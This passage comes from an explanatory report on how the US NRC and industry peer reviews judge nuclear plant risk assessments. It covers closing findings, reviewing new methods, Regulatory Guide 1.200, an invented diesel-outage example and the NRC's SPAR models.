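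Licensees can also influence which findings reviewers record. If a licensee asks for a review against Category I, the reviewers need not write a finding when the PRA meets a requirement only at Category I, although the NRC normally expects Category II. NRC staff said that fire reviews had used this option, and that the staff had to ask licensees to list every requirement their PRAs had failed or met only at Category I. NEI 20-09 keeps the option but tells licensees to identify those requirements in their applications.

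### What a finding looks like

Under NEI 00-02, reviewers gave each observation a letter. An A observation was extremely important, and the licensee had to address it for the PRA to be technically adequate. A B was important and necessary to address, but could wait until the next PRA update. A C was desirable but of marginal importance, a D was editorial or minor, and an S marked a strength.

Later guides replaced the letters with words. A "finding" roughly covers the old A and B, and a "suggestion" covers C and D. A "best practice" is something other licensees might want to copy. The newer scheme is simpler, but it no longer separates the most serious defects from those that could wait.

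Reviewers record each observation on a standard form. Suppose they visit Team B, the imaginary team that left out common-cause failure of its two diesel generators. They might write:

| Part of the form | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Number | SY-B1-01 |
| Observation | The model omits common-cause failure of the diesel generators. The documents do not show why each industry event is impossible at this plant. |
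| Significance | Finding |
| Basis | The omission affects an important accident sequence, and the PRA does not meet SY-B1. |
| Possible resolution | Add a common-cause event to the model and document the method and data. |

The number identifies the first observation on requirement SY-B1. The proposed resolution contains no probability, which is typical. In Anderson's draft, the review sheets do not prescribe particular probabilities or frequencies, and a reviewer who criticises part of a PRA should try to cite a generally accepted reference.

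The licensee gets one round of comments on the draft report. The licensee cannot remove a finding by promising to fix the problem, because the team is judging the PRA as it stood during the visit. The draft guidance makes an exception for minor issues, such as simple calculation errors, if the licensee corrects them before the final report. The NRC's staff disliked this exception because they had already seen a similar allowance for closing findings "creep" from easy documentation fixes to more open-ended work that reviewers might never check.

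### Closing a finding, or explaining it away

Team B can leave the finding open and "disposition" it, which means that each time it uses the PRA in an application, it explains how it has dealt with the finding or why the finding doesn't matter. This may be reasonable if the application hardly depends on the diesels. Alternatively, Team B can close the finding permanently by asking the NRC to review the correction, commissioning another peer review, or using an independent assessment, which is a smaller review that checks only whether the licensee has resolved earlier findings. NEI sent the NRC *Industry Documents Supporting Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Technical Adequacy Process Improvements* along with a draft procedure for closing findings, and Anderson's draft describes the independent assessment in detail.

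Team B first adds the missing common-cause event and updates its documents. It must then decide whether the correction is maintenance or an upgrade. An upgrade is a new method, or a change in scope or capability, that affects the significant accident sequences. The standard lists a new treatment of common-cause failure as a possible example. If Team B already models common-cause failure of its pumps and uses the same method for the diesels, it can argue that the correction is maintenance. If it has never modelled common-cause failure, the change looks like an upgrade and needs a new peer review of that part of the PRA.

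At least two weeks before the visit, Team B sends the assessors the exact wording of the finding and the evidence that it has fixed the problem. Normally two qualified people examine each finding, although one is enough if the finding concerns a single requirement. They check that the new event is in the model Team B actually uses. They also look at a sample of other systems, since a team that left out common-cause failure of its diesels may have left it out elsewhere. They then mark the finding closed, partially closed or open. The licensee must still report a partially closed finding as open. Once the finding is closed, Team B no longer has to mention it in applications, though the NRC can still look at it in an audit.

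After Team B closes the finding, its blackout estimate is still one-tenth of Team A's, because the correction does not affect the teams' disagreements about the grid and the batteries.

The assessors may include people who took part in the original review. They cannot issue new findings, so if they notice another problem, they tell the licensee, which is responsible for following it up. Their report should mention the problem if it is significant. A new peer review also closes all earlier findings within its scope. The new team judges the current PRA against the standard and does not have to check the old findings one by one. If the second team is more lenient than the first, a finding could be closed without anyone having fixed the problem. In a marginal comment, the NRC asked whether a later review could disagree with an earlier finding.

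Licensees don't have to close their findings. Roy Linthicum, speaking for the owners of pressurized water reactors, welcomed this in *Newly Developed Method Requirements* (2020), arguing that open findings do not affect decisions because licensees have to consider them anyway. The NRC accepted that closure should depend on the costs and benefits to the licensee. But according to *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3* (Gilbertson, Vasavada and Weerakkody, 2020), it also required licensees to evaluate how findings affect an application and to make any necessary changes to the PRA before using it.

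Linthicum's argument works only if licensees take the findings seriously, and the NRC's comments on the 2018 draft suggest that some did not. In one comment, the NRC complained that licensees did not even fix the problems reviewers had found. In another, it described a licensee that resolved a finding by saying the reviewer had not understood its method.

### A method that no one has reviewed

Peer reviewers can usually compare a PRA with established practice. This is much harder when the licensee has used a new method, and the problem became serious when licensees began to adopt NFPA 805, a risk-based alternative to the NRC's ordinary fire rules. About half of them developed fire PRAs, and analysts had to invent methods as they went along. The 2009 standard did not define a new method or set requirements for judging one. NRC staff ended up examining the methods themselves through written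 questions, audits and calls. According to Gilbertson and colleagues, the experience led to a "loss of confidence" in the ability of peer reviews to handle new methods.

In principle, reviewers who met an unfamiliar method could label it an "unreviewed analysis method" and leave it to a separate group of experts. The NRC's staff wrote in the margins of Anderson's draft that they had never seen a team do this. They thought experts found it hard to admit that they could not review something in their own field. Instead, reviewers called other people, or talked among themselves until they were convinced they understood the method.

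The NRC and the industry also disagreed about what a favourable review should mean. The industry thought peer reviewers could accept a new method. The NRC's staff thought reviewers could examine and comment on it, but should always record an observation that the licensee had used it, so that the agency would know about the method and could decide for itself.

Risk-informed completion times made the question urgent. Under this programme, a licensee uses its PRA to calculate how long safety equipment may be out of service. Once the NRC has approved the programme, the licensee does not need permission each time. If it later switched to a method that gave lower risk estimates, it could allow itself longer outages without the NRC having seen the method. The NRC first dealt with this through a licence condition requiring its approval for any method outside the boundaries it had already accepted.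 This kept the agency in control but created a lot of work for both sides, as Weerakkody told the NRC's advisory committee.

The PWR Owners Group published the first version of *Newly Developed Method Requirements and Peer Review* (PWROG-19027) in October 2019. The group had developed it in workshops with NEI, the standards committee and the NRC, and used three pilot reviews to refine the wording. The second revision, in 2020, had six high-level requirements and 21 supporting requirements for new methods, which gave reviewers the grading criteria they had lacked. The standards committee was considering these requirements for the next edition of the standard.

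Anderson's draft indicates what reviewers look for. The method's developers should state its scope and limits, justify its assumptions and any changes to the data, identify the uncertainties, and be able to explain any differences from the results of a similar method. Reviewers cannot have developed the method or work directly under someone who did, and there must be at least two of them. Under NEI 20-09, they should also examine the technical evidence in more detail than in an ordinary review. A developer can have a method reviewed on its own, before any licensee has used it in a PRA.

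The 2020 settlement allows peer reviewers to find a new method acceptable without separate NRC approval. In return, the licensee must close every finding on the method before using it, rather than explain why a finding doesn't matter. Otherwise, the method's developer must get the NRC's approval. Any PRA that adopts a new method counts as upgraded, so reviewers must also check how the licensee has applied the method. The part of the report that covers the method goes to the NRC for information, and the 2018 draft said it should be public, with licensee-specific details removed if necessary.

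Anderson (2019) sent the NRC a revised NEI 17-07 and listed a few comments that NEI had not adopted as written. By November 2020 the two sides had resolved all 72 comments, Weerakkody said, and the staff proposed to endorse the guide without exceptions. The agreement gives licensees a quicker way to use better methods and gives the NRC more assurance than an ordinary peer review would. But reviewers judge whether a method is sound, not whether it is the best available, so they could approve two methods for the same task that give different answers, as long as the developers of each could explain the difference.

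### Would another team have found the same problems?

NEI's guides list two purposes that bear on differences between teams' risk estimates. One is to provide a uniform way of judging PRAs, and the other is to identify, over time, where PRAs treat important issues inconsistently. The NRC's staff wanted to delete the second purpose from Anderson's draft because none of the peer review documents had a mechanism for collecting and reporting inconsistencies.

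If peer reviews found the same defect in thirty PRAs, the standards committee could rewrite the requirement behind it. If one team wrote ten findings on human error and another wrote none on a similar PRA, someone could check whether the PRAs or the reviewers differed. The organisation that sponsors a review may keep the report to compile statistics and draw lessons, but outsiders cannot easily compare findings across PRAs because the reports generally belong to the licensees.

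NRC staff described the review of assumptions and uncertainties as hit-or-miss. They gave a hypothetical example of two plants with batteries designed to last four hours. At one plant, reviewers might write an observation because the PRA assumes six hours. If reviewers at the other plant write no observation, its PRA could still assume six hours, because they might have missed the assumption or thought from experience that it was acceptable. The staff made these points in margin comments, which are weaker evidence than a trial in which two teams review the same PRA. But the staff had read many findings, and battery life is one of the assumptions that can change a blackout estimate most.

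The industry can reply that some subjectivity is unavoidable. The standard is deliberately written to leave room for interpretation, and NEI warns reviewers not to focus so much on one discrepancy that they lose sight of the whole PRA. The industry also tries to limit differences between teams. Leaders receive training, the team calibrates its judgments on the first evening, and anyone unsure what a requirement means can ask the standards committee for an interpretation that later teams can use. NEI also sees value in the reviews beyond the grades, because reviewers recommend improvements and exchange techniques with the licensee's analysts.

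These measures probably help, but they can't show how much two teams would still differ. An earlier version of the text listed "an anticipated evolving level of consistency from review to review" among the benefits of peer review. NRC staff commented that if the industry was still striving for this after almost 20 years, perhaps it was "doing something fundamentally wrong". NEI's 2020 guide for new reactor types does not contain the phrase. It still lists identifying inconsistencies as a purpose of peer review, but none of its 14 steps makes anyone responsible for doing so.

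## Deciding how far to rely on a reviewed model

After a peer review, the licensee has a graded PRA and a list of findings. NRC staff must then judge whether the PRA is good enough for their decision and how much of it to check themselves. They set out their procedure in Regulatory Guide 1.200.

### What the staff check themselves

The current version, the NRC's *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, distinguishes between the base PRA and its use in an application. The base PRA is the licensee's standing model of the plant. In an application, analysts use part of that model or alter it to answer a particular question, for example by marking one diesel generator as unavailable. The base PRA must always be acceptable, but an application needs only the parts relevant to the question.

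The usual way to show that a base PRA is acceptable is to build it to a standard the NRC has endorsed and have it peer reviewed under an endorsed procedure. The staff can then limit their own checks to the relevant findings and the most important assumptions. They judge four things:

| Characteristic | What the staff want to know | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the PRA cover the right accidents, causes and operating conditions? | A decision about fire doors rests on a PRA with no fires in it |
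| Technical elements | Did the analysts carry out each step of a PRA properly? | The model has no common-cause failures |
| Level of detail | Does the model capture shared dependencies? | Two "independent" pumps draw power from the same supply |
| Plant representation | Does the model match the plant as built and operated? | The licensee replaced a pump after the last update |

Peer reviewers mainly check the technical elements of a PRA. They cannot settle in advance whether its scope is sufficient, because that depends on what the licensee later wants to use it for. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, a request to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer may need only part of the PRA, while sorting all of a plant's equipment by its importance to safety may need the complete model. A mistake in modelling a remote cooling pump might not matter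 for the diesel generator request but put the pump in the wrong group when the equipment is sorted.

Licensees do not have to follow the guide, and the NRC will consider other methods if they have a sound basis. For some newer plants, though, an endorsement has legal force. NRC regulations require a company with a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, to have a PRA before it loads fuel. The PRA must cover every type of initiating event and operating mode for which an NRC-endorsed standard existed a year earlier. If the NRC endorsed a standard for reactors that are shut down, these companies would eventually have to model shutdown accidents too.

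### Endorsement with exceptions

The NRC endorses the standard with changes. For each passage, its staff either state that they have no objection or describe a problem and give wording that would resolve it. A licensee that relies on the endorsement has to meet the standard with these changes.

The staff also changed the text on peer review because they thought the 2009 version made a review sound like an audit against a list of requirements. They added that reviewers must also judge whether the important assumptions are appropriate. Under the 2009 text, a review team could confirm that the licensee had documented an eight-hour battery life without asking whether eight hours was reasonable.

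The NRC staff also take no position on the handbooks and reports that the standard cites. An analyst who follows a cited handbook therefore cannot assume that the NRC has approved its method unless the agency has endorsed the handbook separately.

In 2020 the staff also replaced the standard's definitions of PRA maintenance and PRA upgrade with ones derived from the PWR Owners Group's document on new methods. Only an upgrade needs a new peer review, so the definition of an upgrade determines how often outside analysts look at a changed model.

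Designers of a reactor that has not been built cannot meet some requirements as written. They cannot, for example, walk through the building to look for pipes that might flood a switchboard, or collect failure data from its pumps. The NRC wrote separate guidance that identifies the ones they cannot meet and explains how to meet other requirements.

### From the trial version to Revision 3

The staff published a draft of the guide in November 2002. The public comments were positive, but the NRC decided that testing the guide on real applications was the best way to resolve the remaining technical issues. It issued the first version for trial use rather than as a final staff position. The five-plant trial described earlier came next.

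| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Trial version | February 2004 | Applied ASME's standard and the industry's peer review guide to pilot applications |
| Revision 1 | January 2007 | Turned the trial guide into a final staff position |
| Revision 2 | March 2009 | Endorsed the combined ASME/ANS standard, which added fires, earthquakes and other external hazards |
| Revision 3 | December 2020 | Endorsed NEI 17-07 and the peer review of new methods, along with alternative requirements for earthquake PRAs |

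The trial version created a practical problem because in 2004 there was a usable standard for accidents that start inside a plant at full power, but none yet for fires or for reactors that were shut down. If the NRC had waited for a full set, it would have had to stop making risk-informed decisions for years. In July 2004 the staff sent the commissioners a plan, SECY-04-0118, that would let licensees keep using their existing methods until the relevant guidance was ready. As each standard arrived, the NRC would expect PRAs to meet it for the decisions it covered. In a later phase, a single base PRA would be good enough for all the uses the agency then foresaw.

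The phases took longer than hoped. The NRC was still waiting for final standards on shutdown and on larger radioactive releases when it last updated its account of the programme, in March 2025. It expects to endorse them in the next technical revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200, together with the 2022 edition of the main standard.

That revision has not appeared. In February 2022 NRC staff released a proposed Revision 4, *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395*, before the agency's managers or lawyers had reviewed it. The draft dealt mainly with a planned rule that would require PRAs from more applicants for new reactors. Revision 3 is still the latest in the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, updated in August 2025. Licensees who want to rely on the endorsement therefore follow the 2009 addenda, including Category III, which the standards committee has since abolished.

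### A longer repair time for a diesel generator

An invented application illustrates the procedure. The imaginary plant with two diesel generators may run for up to three days with one out of service, a common limit at American plants, and must then shut down. Its owner wants to overhaul one of the engines while the reactor is running. The work takes more than three days, so the owner asks the NRC to extend the limit to 14, supporting the request with Team B's PRA, corrected after the peer review.

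The staff first check the PRA's scope. Diesels matter most when the plant loses grid power, so the PRA has to cover the main ways that can happen. Suppose Team B has modelled equipment faults and fires but not high winds. The guide does not rule out a PRA with this gap. The licensee can make a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the missing risk or limit the request, for instance by promising not to start an overhaul when forecasters expect severe storms.

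The staff next consider the peer reviewers' findings. The finding on common-cause failure of the diesels is closed, so the staff do not need to review it again. Another finding, on flooding in a building with no electrical equipment, is still open, but the staff accept the licensee's explanation that it cannot affect the result.

The staff then send written questions about what remains to be checked, Team B's assumptions. They ask why the team expects the batteries to last eight hours, whether operators have ever practised switching off the unneeded loads within a time limit, and why the team gave so little weight to the regional record of grid failures. They also ask how the result would change if Team B is wrong.

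### Assumptions on which experts differ

The NRC's main guidance on such questions is NUREG-1855, a report on uncertainty in PRAs that it published in 2009 and revised in 2017. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) wrote companion guides for the industry.

Analysts start by listing the places where the PRA depends on a debatable modelling choice. EPRI supplies a list of issues that arise at many plants, including grid stability, battery life, whether rooms overheat without cooling, and the basis for human error probabilities. The analysts add any issues specific to their own plant and remove those irrelevant to the application.

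They can also set aside an issue that has a consensus model, meaning a published and reviewed approach that the relevant specialists have widely adopted. The licensee does not have to defend a consensus model against every alternative. Similarly, the NRC's trial version of Regulatory Guide 1.200 defined a key source of uncertainty as an issue that has no consensus approach and where the choice of approach is known to affect the results. Its examples were the choice of data source, success criteria, the human reliability model, and the model of leaks from the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps.

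For each remaining issue, the analysts repeat the calculation with a reasonable alternative assumption. If the result stays on the same side of the NRC's limit, nobody has to resolve the disagreement for this decision. If it crosses the limit, the original assumption is key, and the licensee has to justify it or address the risk.

For a single outage, the NRC regards an added core damage probability below 1E-6 as small. With one diesel in pieces, a blackout requires only the other to fail, so the probability of having no diesel power rises from 0.0035 to 0.05. The added probability of core damage is:

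grid losses per year × (0.05 − 0.0035) × probability that nobody restores power in time × 14/365

Team B's figures are 0.012 grid losses a year and a probability of 0.037 that nobody restores power in time, which gives 7.9E-7. The alternatives are Team A's:

| Assumptions | Added probability of core damage in 14 days |
|---|---|
| Team B's own | 7.9E-7 |
| More weight on regional grid data (0.020 losses a year) | 1.3E-6 |
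| Four-hour batteries (0.1 chance of not restoring power in time) | 2.1E-6 |
| Both changes | 3.6E-6 |

The result stays below the limit only under Team B's own assumptions, so both issues are key. The last row is also the answer Team A would have given. A sensitivity calculation can therefore reproduce another team's estimate from a single model, but only if someone tries that team's assumptions.

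The NRC could press for better evidence, such as timed drills in which operators shed the loads. Alternatively, the licensee could ask for a shorter outage. Even with four-hour batteries, a six-day outage would stay under the limit if the grid figure is right. The licensee could also reduce the risk. The NRC can accept an added probability of up to 1E-5 if the licensee takes effective compensating measures, and its electrical engineers normally expect a substitute power source for diesel outages of up to 14 days anyway.

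Suppose the owner hires a portable generator that works nine times out of ten. On the most pessimistic assumptions in the table, the added probability falls from 3.6E-6 to about 1.2E-7. The staff then don't need to decide which team is right about the batteries. They approve the 14 days on condition that the generator is on site and tested, and that nobody works on the remaining diesel or the grid connection during the overhaul.

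This is an attractive way to deal with disagreement, and it often takes less work than settling the argument. But it works only if the staff vary the right assumption. If Team B had left out an accident sequence, the staff would learn nothing about it by changing the battery life.

### What the NRC gains and what it gives up

The main argument for the procedure is that the staff's time is limited. A PRA contains thousands of basic events, and most make no difference to a given request. In the invented application, a specialist would have learned less about the request from a month of checking fault trees for the reactor's cooling pumps than from asking two questions about batteries and storms. The NRC also expects the procedure to make its reviews more consistent, because different staff members concentrate on the same kinds of issue.

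The NRC relies on people whose employers own or serve nuclear plants to tell it where a model is weak. As the previous section described, its staff considered peer reviewers' treatment of assumptions inconsistent. If reviewers miss an optimistic assumption, they write no finding about it, and the licensee's analysts may not list it as a source of uncertainty if they think it is obviously correct. The NRC staff would then have to notice the assumption themselves, in a model they have mostly agreed not to examine.

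EPRI's generic list reduces this danger for familiar issues. Staff can ask about battery life at any plant, whether or not the peer reviewers mentioned it. The list is less useful for assumptions that depend on a plant's design, such as how many cooling water pumps Hope Creek's diesels need. For these, the NRC relies heavily on the peer reviewers who visited the plant.

The staff can still look deeper when they have reason to. The NRC draft of Revision 4 mentions new reactors, unusual requests and novel methods as grounds for a more thorough review. These grounds are sensible, but they would not lead staff to look deeper at an ordinary request based on an ordinary method with an unusually favourable input. A few random checks, in which staff fully examined part of a reviewed model, would give the agency some idea of how much the reviewers miss.

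The arrangement works best when the result is well below the limit, or when the licensee can add a safeguard such as the portable generator. It is weakest when the result only just meets the limit and depends on a few of the licensee's own judgments.

### New reactor types

Regulatory Guide 1.200 applies to light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water and make up the whole American commercial fleet. In March 2022, the NRC issued a trial guide, Regulatory Guide 1.247, for other designs, such as those cooled by gas or molten salt. The trial guide endorses a separate ASME/ANS standard and NEI 20-09, the peer review guide for new reactor types.

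An acceptable PRA under this guide has a wider scope, covering all sources of radioactive material at the plant, all hazards and all operating states, and following accidents from the initiating event to their effects outside the plant. The guide does not use the idea of a base PRA, because many applicants will submit a PRA before they have finished the design. Less operating experience is also available for checking these models. Peer reviewers of a light-water PRA can compare its pump failure estimates with decades of records, but a developer of a new reactor may have no similar plant to draw on.

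The first trial period ended in May 2024. On 20 August 2026 the NRC issued Revision 1, again for trial use. According to its notice, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), the agency made minimal changes so that applicants could keep using the guide while staff worked on the remaining technical issues. Comments closed on 19 October, and a three-year trial follows. The guide will remain provisional until at least late 2029, more than seven years after it first appeared. The trial version of Regulatory Guide 1.200 became final in less than three years, but the NRC could test it on a large fleet of operating plants.

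The NRC staff are also preparing to review risk assessments that are not PRAs. In August 2026 they asked for comments on draft guidance, *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026), which covers both PRAs and "other systematic risk evaluations". Simpler methods may suit a small reactor with few ways to fail. But the ASME/ANS requirements and the peer review guides were written for PRAs, so reviewers would have less to judge other methods against.

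### The 2026 rule proposals

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Two of the resulting proposals cover much of reactor licensing and would affect PRA to different degrees.

The September 2026 proposal appears to have little direct effect on the PRA standard or peer review. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists ten main changes, including less routine reporting, more flexible control-room staffing and a more risk-informed approach to earthquake design, but none of them addresses the standard or peer review. The earthquake change could still make PRA results more important if designers use them to decide how strong a component has to be.

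*Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an earlier NRC proposal from July, goes further. It would change the rule that determines when a licensee may alter its plant without the NRC's prior approval. At present, a licensee needs approval if the alteration would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of certain accidents or in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions. The proposal would let the licensee use quantitative risk results to show that the increase is minimal.

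As with risk-informed completion times, a licensee could then act on its own PRA result before the NRC had asked any questions. Inspectors could examine the calculation later, but the licensee might already have altered the plant. An optimistic team would need permission less often than a cautious one. The case for the change is that many alterations are trivial and a calculated increase in risk is easier to check than an engineer's opinion that the effect is minimal. Whether the change is safe depends largely on the standard and peer review the NRC requires for these PRAs.

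The same proposal would let licensees change some of the methods in their safety analyses without prior review, if they adopt an acceptable programme for verifying and validating their models and quantifying the uncertainty. This resembles the 2020 settlement on new PRA methods. Licensees and applicants could also propose risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements. The NRC estimated that the whole proposal would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

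Comments on the July proposal closed on 31 August, and the ANS's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December as the expected date of the final rule. In a letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026), senators counted 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under the executive order and questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect on safety and independent oversight.

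One outside check on the NRC's judgment is also becoming narrower. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards questioned the staff about peer review and new methods in 2020. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a rule under which the committee will concentrate on novel and safety-significant issues. Those would clearly include a new kind of reactor, but might not include a revised guide on the quality of PRAs for existing plants.

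## Building the regulator's own plant models

The standard, the peer review and Regulatory Guide 1.200 all concern PRAs that licensees build. The NRC also has its own PRAs, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, which cover every operating reactor in the United States. Its analysts use them mainly to estimate how dangerous a real event or a faulty component was, including in enforcement cases. Idaho National Laboratory, the government research centre that builds the models, says they are the reason the NRC can have confidence in the licensees' analyses.

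That reason holds only to the extent that the models are independent of the licensees. In November 2005, members of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards spent a day questioning the people who built the models. Some of the answers in the transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability & Probabilistic Risk Assessment Subcommittee* (2005), are frank.

### From a template to a plant

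The laboratory starts with standard event trees, one set for PWRs and another for BWRs. They cover a standard list of initiating events, including pipe breaks of several sizes, loss of offsite power, loss of feedwater, and failures of electrical buses, cooling water and compressed air. If the licensee's PRA contains an unusual initiating event that contributes at least 1% of the plant's CDF, the modellers add it.

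The modellers represented each plant's own design in the fault trees. For auxiliary feedwater, the backup water supply to a PWR's steam generators, they chose whichever of 11 basic layouts matched the plant, then added its particular valves, power supplies and cooling. These fault trees are usually less detailed than the licensee's. In 2005 many represented electrical power only down to the main divisions, whereas a typical licensee also modelled the lower-voltage equipment.

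All the models use the same failure probabilities, which in 2005 came from industry-wide records for 1998 to 2002. For common-cause failures, they all use the alpha factor method, one of the four that the PRA standard accepts for important events. The laboratory keeps the numbers in one master list, so it can change a pump's failure rate once and update every model.

Some simplifying assumptions are also common to all the models. Robert Buell and John Schroeder of Idaho National Laboratory went through the main ones with the committee:

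| Standard assumption in 2005 | Likely effect on the estimated CDF |
|---|---|
| Nobody restores power after the batteries run out | Raises it |
| If both diesels start but later fail, the time they ran does not count towards restoring power | Raises it, by about a factor of five for those cut sets |
| Operators recognise what kind of accident they face, with two exceptions | Lowers it |
| Nobody has miscalibrated an instrument before the accident | Lowers it |
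| Operators do not make matters worse by taking a wrong action | Lowers it |
| A common cause disables equipment in only one system | Lowers it |

The modellers had reasons for each assumption. Once the batteries are flat, for example, the emergency lights may be out and workers may have to reconnect the electrical buses by hand, one at a time. But the core might stay covered for several more hours, so Buell counted this assumption among the models' main uncertainties. The fivefold error for diesels that fail while running has less effect than its size suggests, because those cut sets are a small fraction of the total.

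### SPAR-H and the judgment that remains

The models use one method for human error, SPAR-H. The analyst first decides whether operators have to work out what is wrong (diagnosis), carry out a known step (action), or both. The method's manual starts from an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight conditions, including the time available, stress, complexity, training and the quality of the procedures. Each rating carries a multiplier:

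human error probability = starting value × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

(A correction keeps the answer below 1 when three or more conditions are unfavourable.)

The operators at the imaginary plant have to switch off unneeded loads to make the batteries last eight hours. One analyst rates their stress as high and the task as moderately complex. Each rating doubles the probability of error, which gives 0.04 for diagnosis and 0.004 for action, or 0.044 in total. A colleague rates the stress as extreme and the task as highly complex. Each of those ratings multiplies the probability by five, and the total is 0.275. The two estimates differ by a factor of about six, even though the analysts used the same method on the same action.

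Using SPAR-H therefore settles the choice of method, but analysts can still disagree about the ratings. The software lets them express doubt about a rating. In an example Schroeder showed the committee, an analyst is 90% sure that the operators are highly trained but thinks there is a 10% chance that their training is only average. The analyst can enter both ratings and get a range of probabilities.

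George Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting, asked why the NRC had not used ATHEANA, a more elaborate method that the agency had developed itself. Another member, Richard Denning, thought the simpler method suited the purpose because the NRC's modellers were looking at general values across many plants, whereas a licensee should study its own emergency procedures in detail. Apostolakis also complained more broadly that the staff seemed to avoid questions of model uncertainty by declaring that they used a particular model (Thornsbury 2006, *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee*). This is a fair criticism of standardization in general. If experts disagree about how to estimate human error, choosing one method for the whole fleet makes the SPAR models consistent but does not make that method more likely to be right.

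The method for analyzing operator actions in the SPAR models may also change. The NRC is testing a newer one, IDHEAS-ECA, on selected actions from the models, partly to learn how much it would alter their results (Coyne, 2024, *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*).

### From two event trees to 67 models

The SPAR models grew out of the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which the NRC set up in 1979 to estimate how close real events had come to causing core damage. The programme's analysts needed something quick to use. At first they had only simplified event trees, and the S in SPAR originally stood for "simplified".

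| Date | What the NRC had |
|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Two sets of event trees, one for PWRs and one for BWRs |
| From about 1994 | The first SPAR models, followed by a set of 72 that linked event trees to fault trees |
| 2005 | 72 models that also included support systems, more initiating events and uncertainty calculations |
| 2015 | 75 models for 99 reactors, 22 of them with fires and external hazards |
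| 2024 | 67 models for all operating reactors, all with earthquakes and high winds, 23 with fires |

There are fewer models than reactors because similar units at one site can share a model. The number has fallen since 2015 as plants have closed. The NRC also has six models of new reactor designs. The models for operating plants all estimate the risk of core damage at full power, but only some cover more than that. In 2005 the staff planned only 15 to 20 models of reactors during shutdown, although Apostolakis pointed out that in earlier PRAs the risk during shutdown was comparable to that at full power.

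Don Marksberry of the NRC told the committee that the programme had cost $7.2 million since about 1994, or roughly $100,000 for each of the 72 models. One member called this a bargain. The figure excludes the cost of the licensees' own PRAs, which the laboratory used as a source. Without them, the models would surely have cost much more. The figure also predates most of the work on fires and earthquakes.

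Keeping the models current has been harder than building them. In *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, a report for 2015, the NRC staff gave a goal of 10 to 12 significant updates a year but had completed six because of limited resources. Nine years later, Coyne reported that the NRC was still working to raise the number from six to twelve. At six a year, each plant's model is updated about every eleven years, and doubling the rate would shorten that to about five and a half.

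The models are less neglected than those figures suggest. In 2015 the laboratory also made smaller changes to about 30 models at the request of analysts who were studying particular events, and it was updating the failure data in all 75. But the NRC deliberately does not keep every improvement. An analyst studying one faulty valve may add a lot of detail about that valve, which makes the model uneven and harder to maintain, so the laboratory keeps only the changes that are generally useful.

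### Why standardize

An analyst who has learned to use one SPAR model can use any of them. Licensees build their PRAs on several software platforms, each with its own conventions, and may have only one or two people who can run the calculations. During plant visits, Schroeder had watched NRC staff ask what would happen if one diesel generator failed. The licensee's analysts might need half the morning to find out. Buell could run an analysis on all 72 SPAR models in four or five hours.

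Standardizing also makes it easier to interpret differences between plants. In the Individual Plant Examinations, a high CDF might have come from a weak design or a cautious team. If every model uses the same failure rates and rules, most of the remaining differences should come from the design. Buell argued that a plant with unusual SPAR results is probably a real outlier.

He showed the committee SPAR estimates of core damage from station blackout. The highest was around 1E-5 a year, and the lowest was nearly a hundred times smaller. The modellers could explain most of the difference by the plants' equipment. Some plants at the low end had backup power from a hydroelectric station through underground cables, and others had four electrical divisions and extra generators. A plant at the high end might have only two divisions, no additional backup, and reactor coolant pumps whose seals could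 fail if they lost cooling.

Even so, the licensee of one plant with a high estimate strongly disagreed. Its BWR had a cooling water system unlike any other, and its operators relied on other equipment in unusual ways. The NRC had asked for documents before it would give the plant credit for this. An outlier among the SPAR models can therefore mean that the plant is unusually risky, or that the standard assumptions don't fit its unusual features well.

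### The objection to industry-wide data

Apostolakis doubted that all the plants should share the same failure data. He said a PRA was meant to describe a particular plant, so "the standardization can go only so far", and an industry average might not apply. He added that average data left out the effect of a plant's safety culture, meaning how seriously its managers and workers take safety. The SPAR models for two plants would use the same pump failure data even if one plant maintained its pumps much better than the other.

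Michael Cheok of the NRC replied that the staff were looking for the best balance between a standard model and a plant-specific one. They wanted to compare plants without the influence of each plant's own data, but could switch to that data when they analysed a particular event. Denning liked this arrangement, provided that the analysts then looked at the plant's own prediction and tried to understand the difference.

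There is a good statistical argument for the staff's position. Suppose a diesel generator fails one test in a hundred on average, and a plant tests each of its two diesels once a month, which makes 120 tests in five years. A plant with average diesels would have about a 30% chance of recording no failures and a 12% chance of recording three or more. Anyone who treated such records as the diesels' true failure rates would see large differences between plants that were due to luck.

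The argument is weaker where there is good reason to expect a difference. Denning asked about plants in areas exposed to hurricanes, where it may take much longer to restore the grid. Schroeder confirmed that the basic SPAR models did not account for this. A study of grid failures had looked for regional differences, but the models gave every plant the same recovery times. An analyst can change those times for a particular case, but a comparison across the fleet would make a plant on a stormy coast look safer than it is.

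### What the modellers take from the licensee

The SPAR models do not standardize battery life. Each contains a figure for its own plant, and in 2005 these ranged from about two hours to twelve. Apostolakis asked what the modellers would do if a licensee said eleven hours and they suspected that seven was closer. Buell said they had no way to check: "Basically we have to rely on what they tell us." Apostolakis suggested using a range of values. The software could not do this at the time. Schroeder thought the feature would be easy to add, but deciding how likely each value was would be harder.

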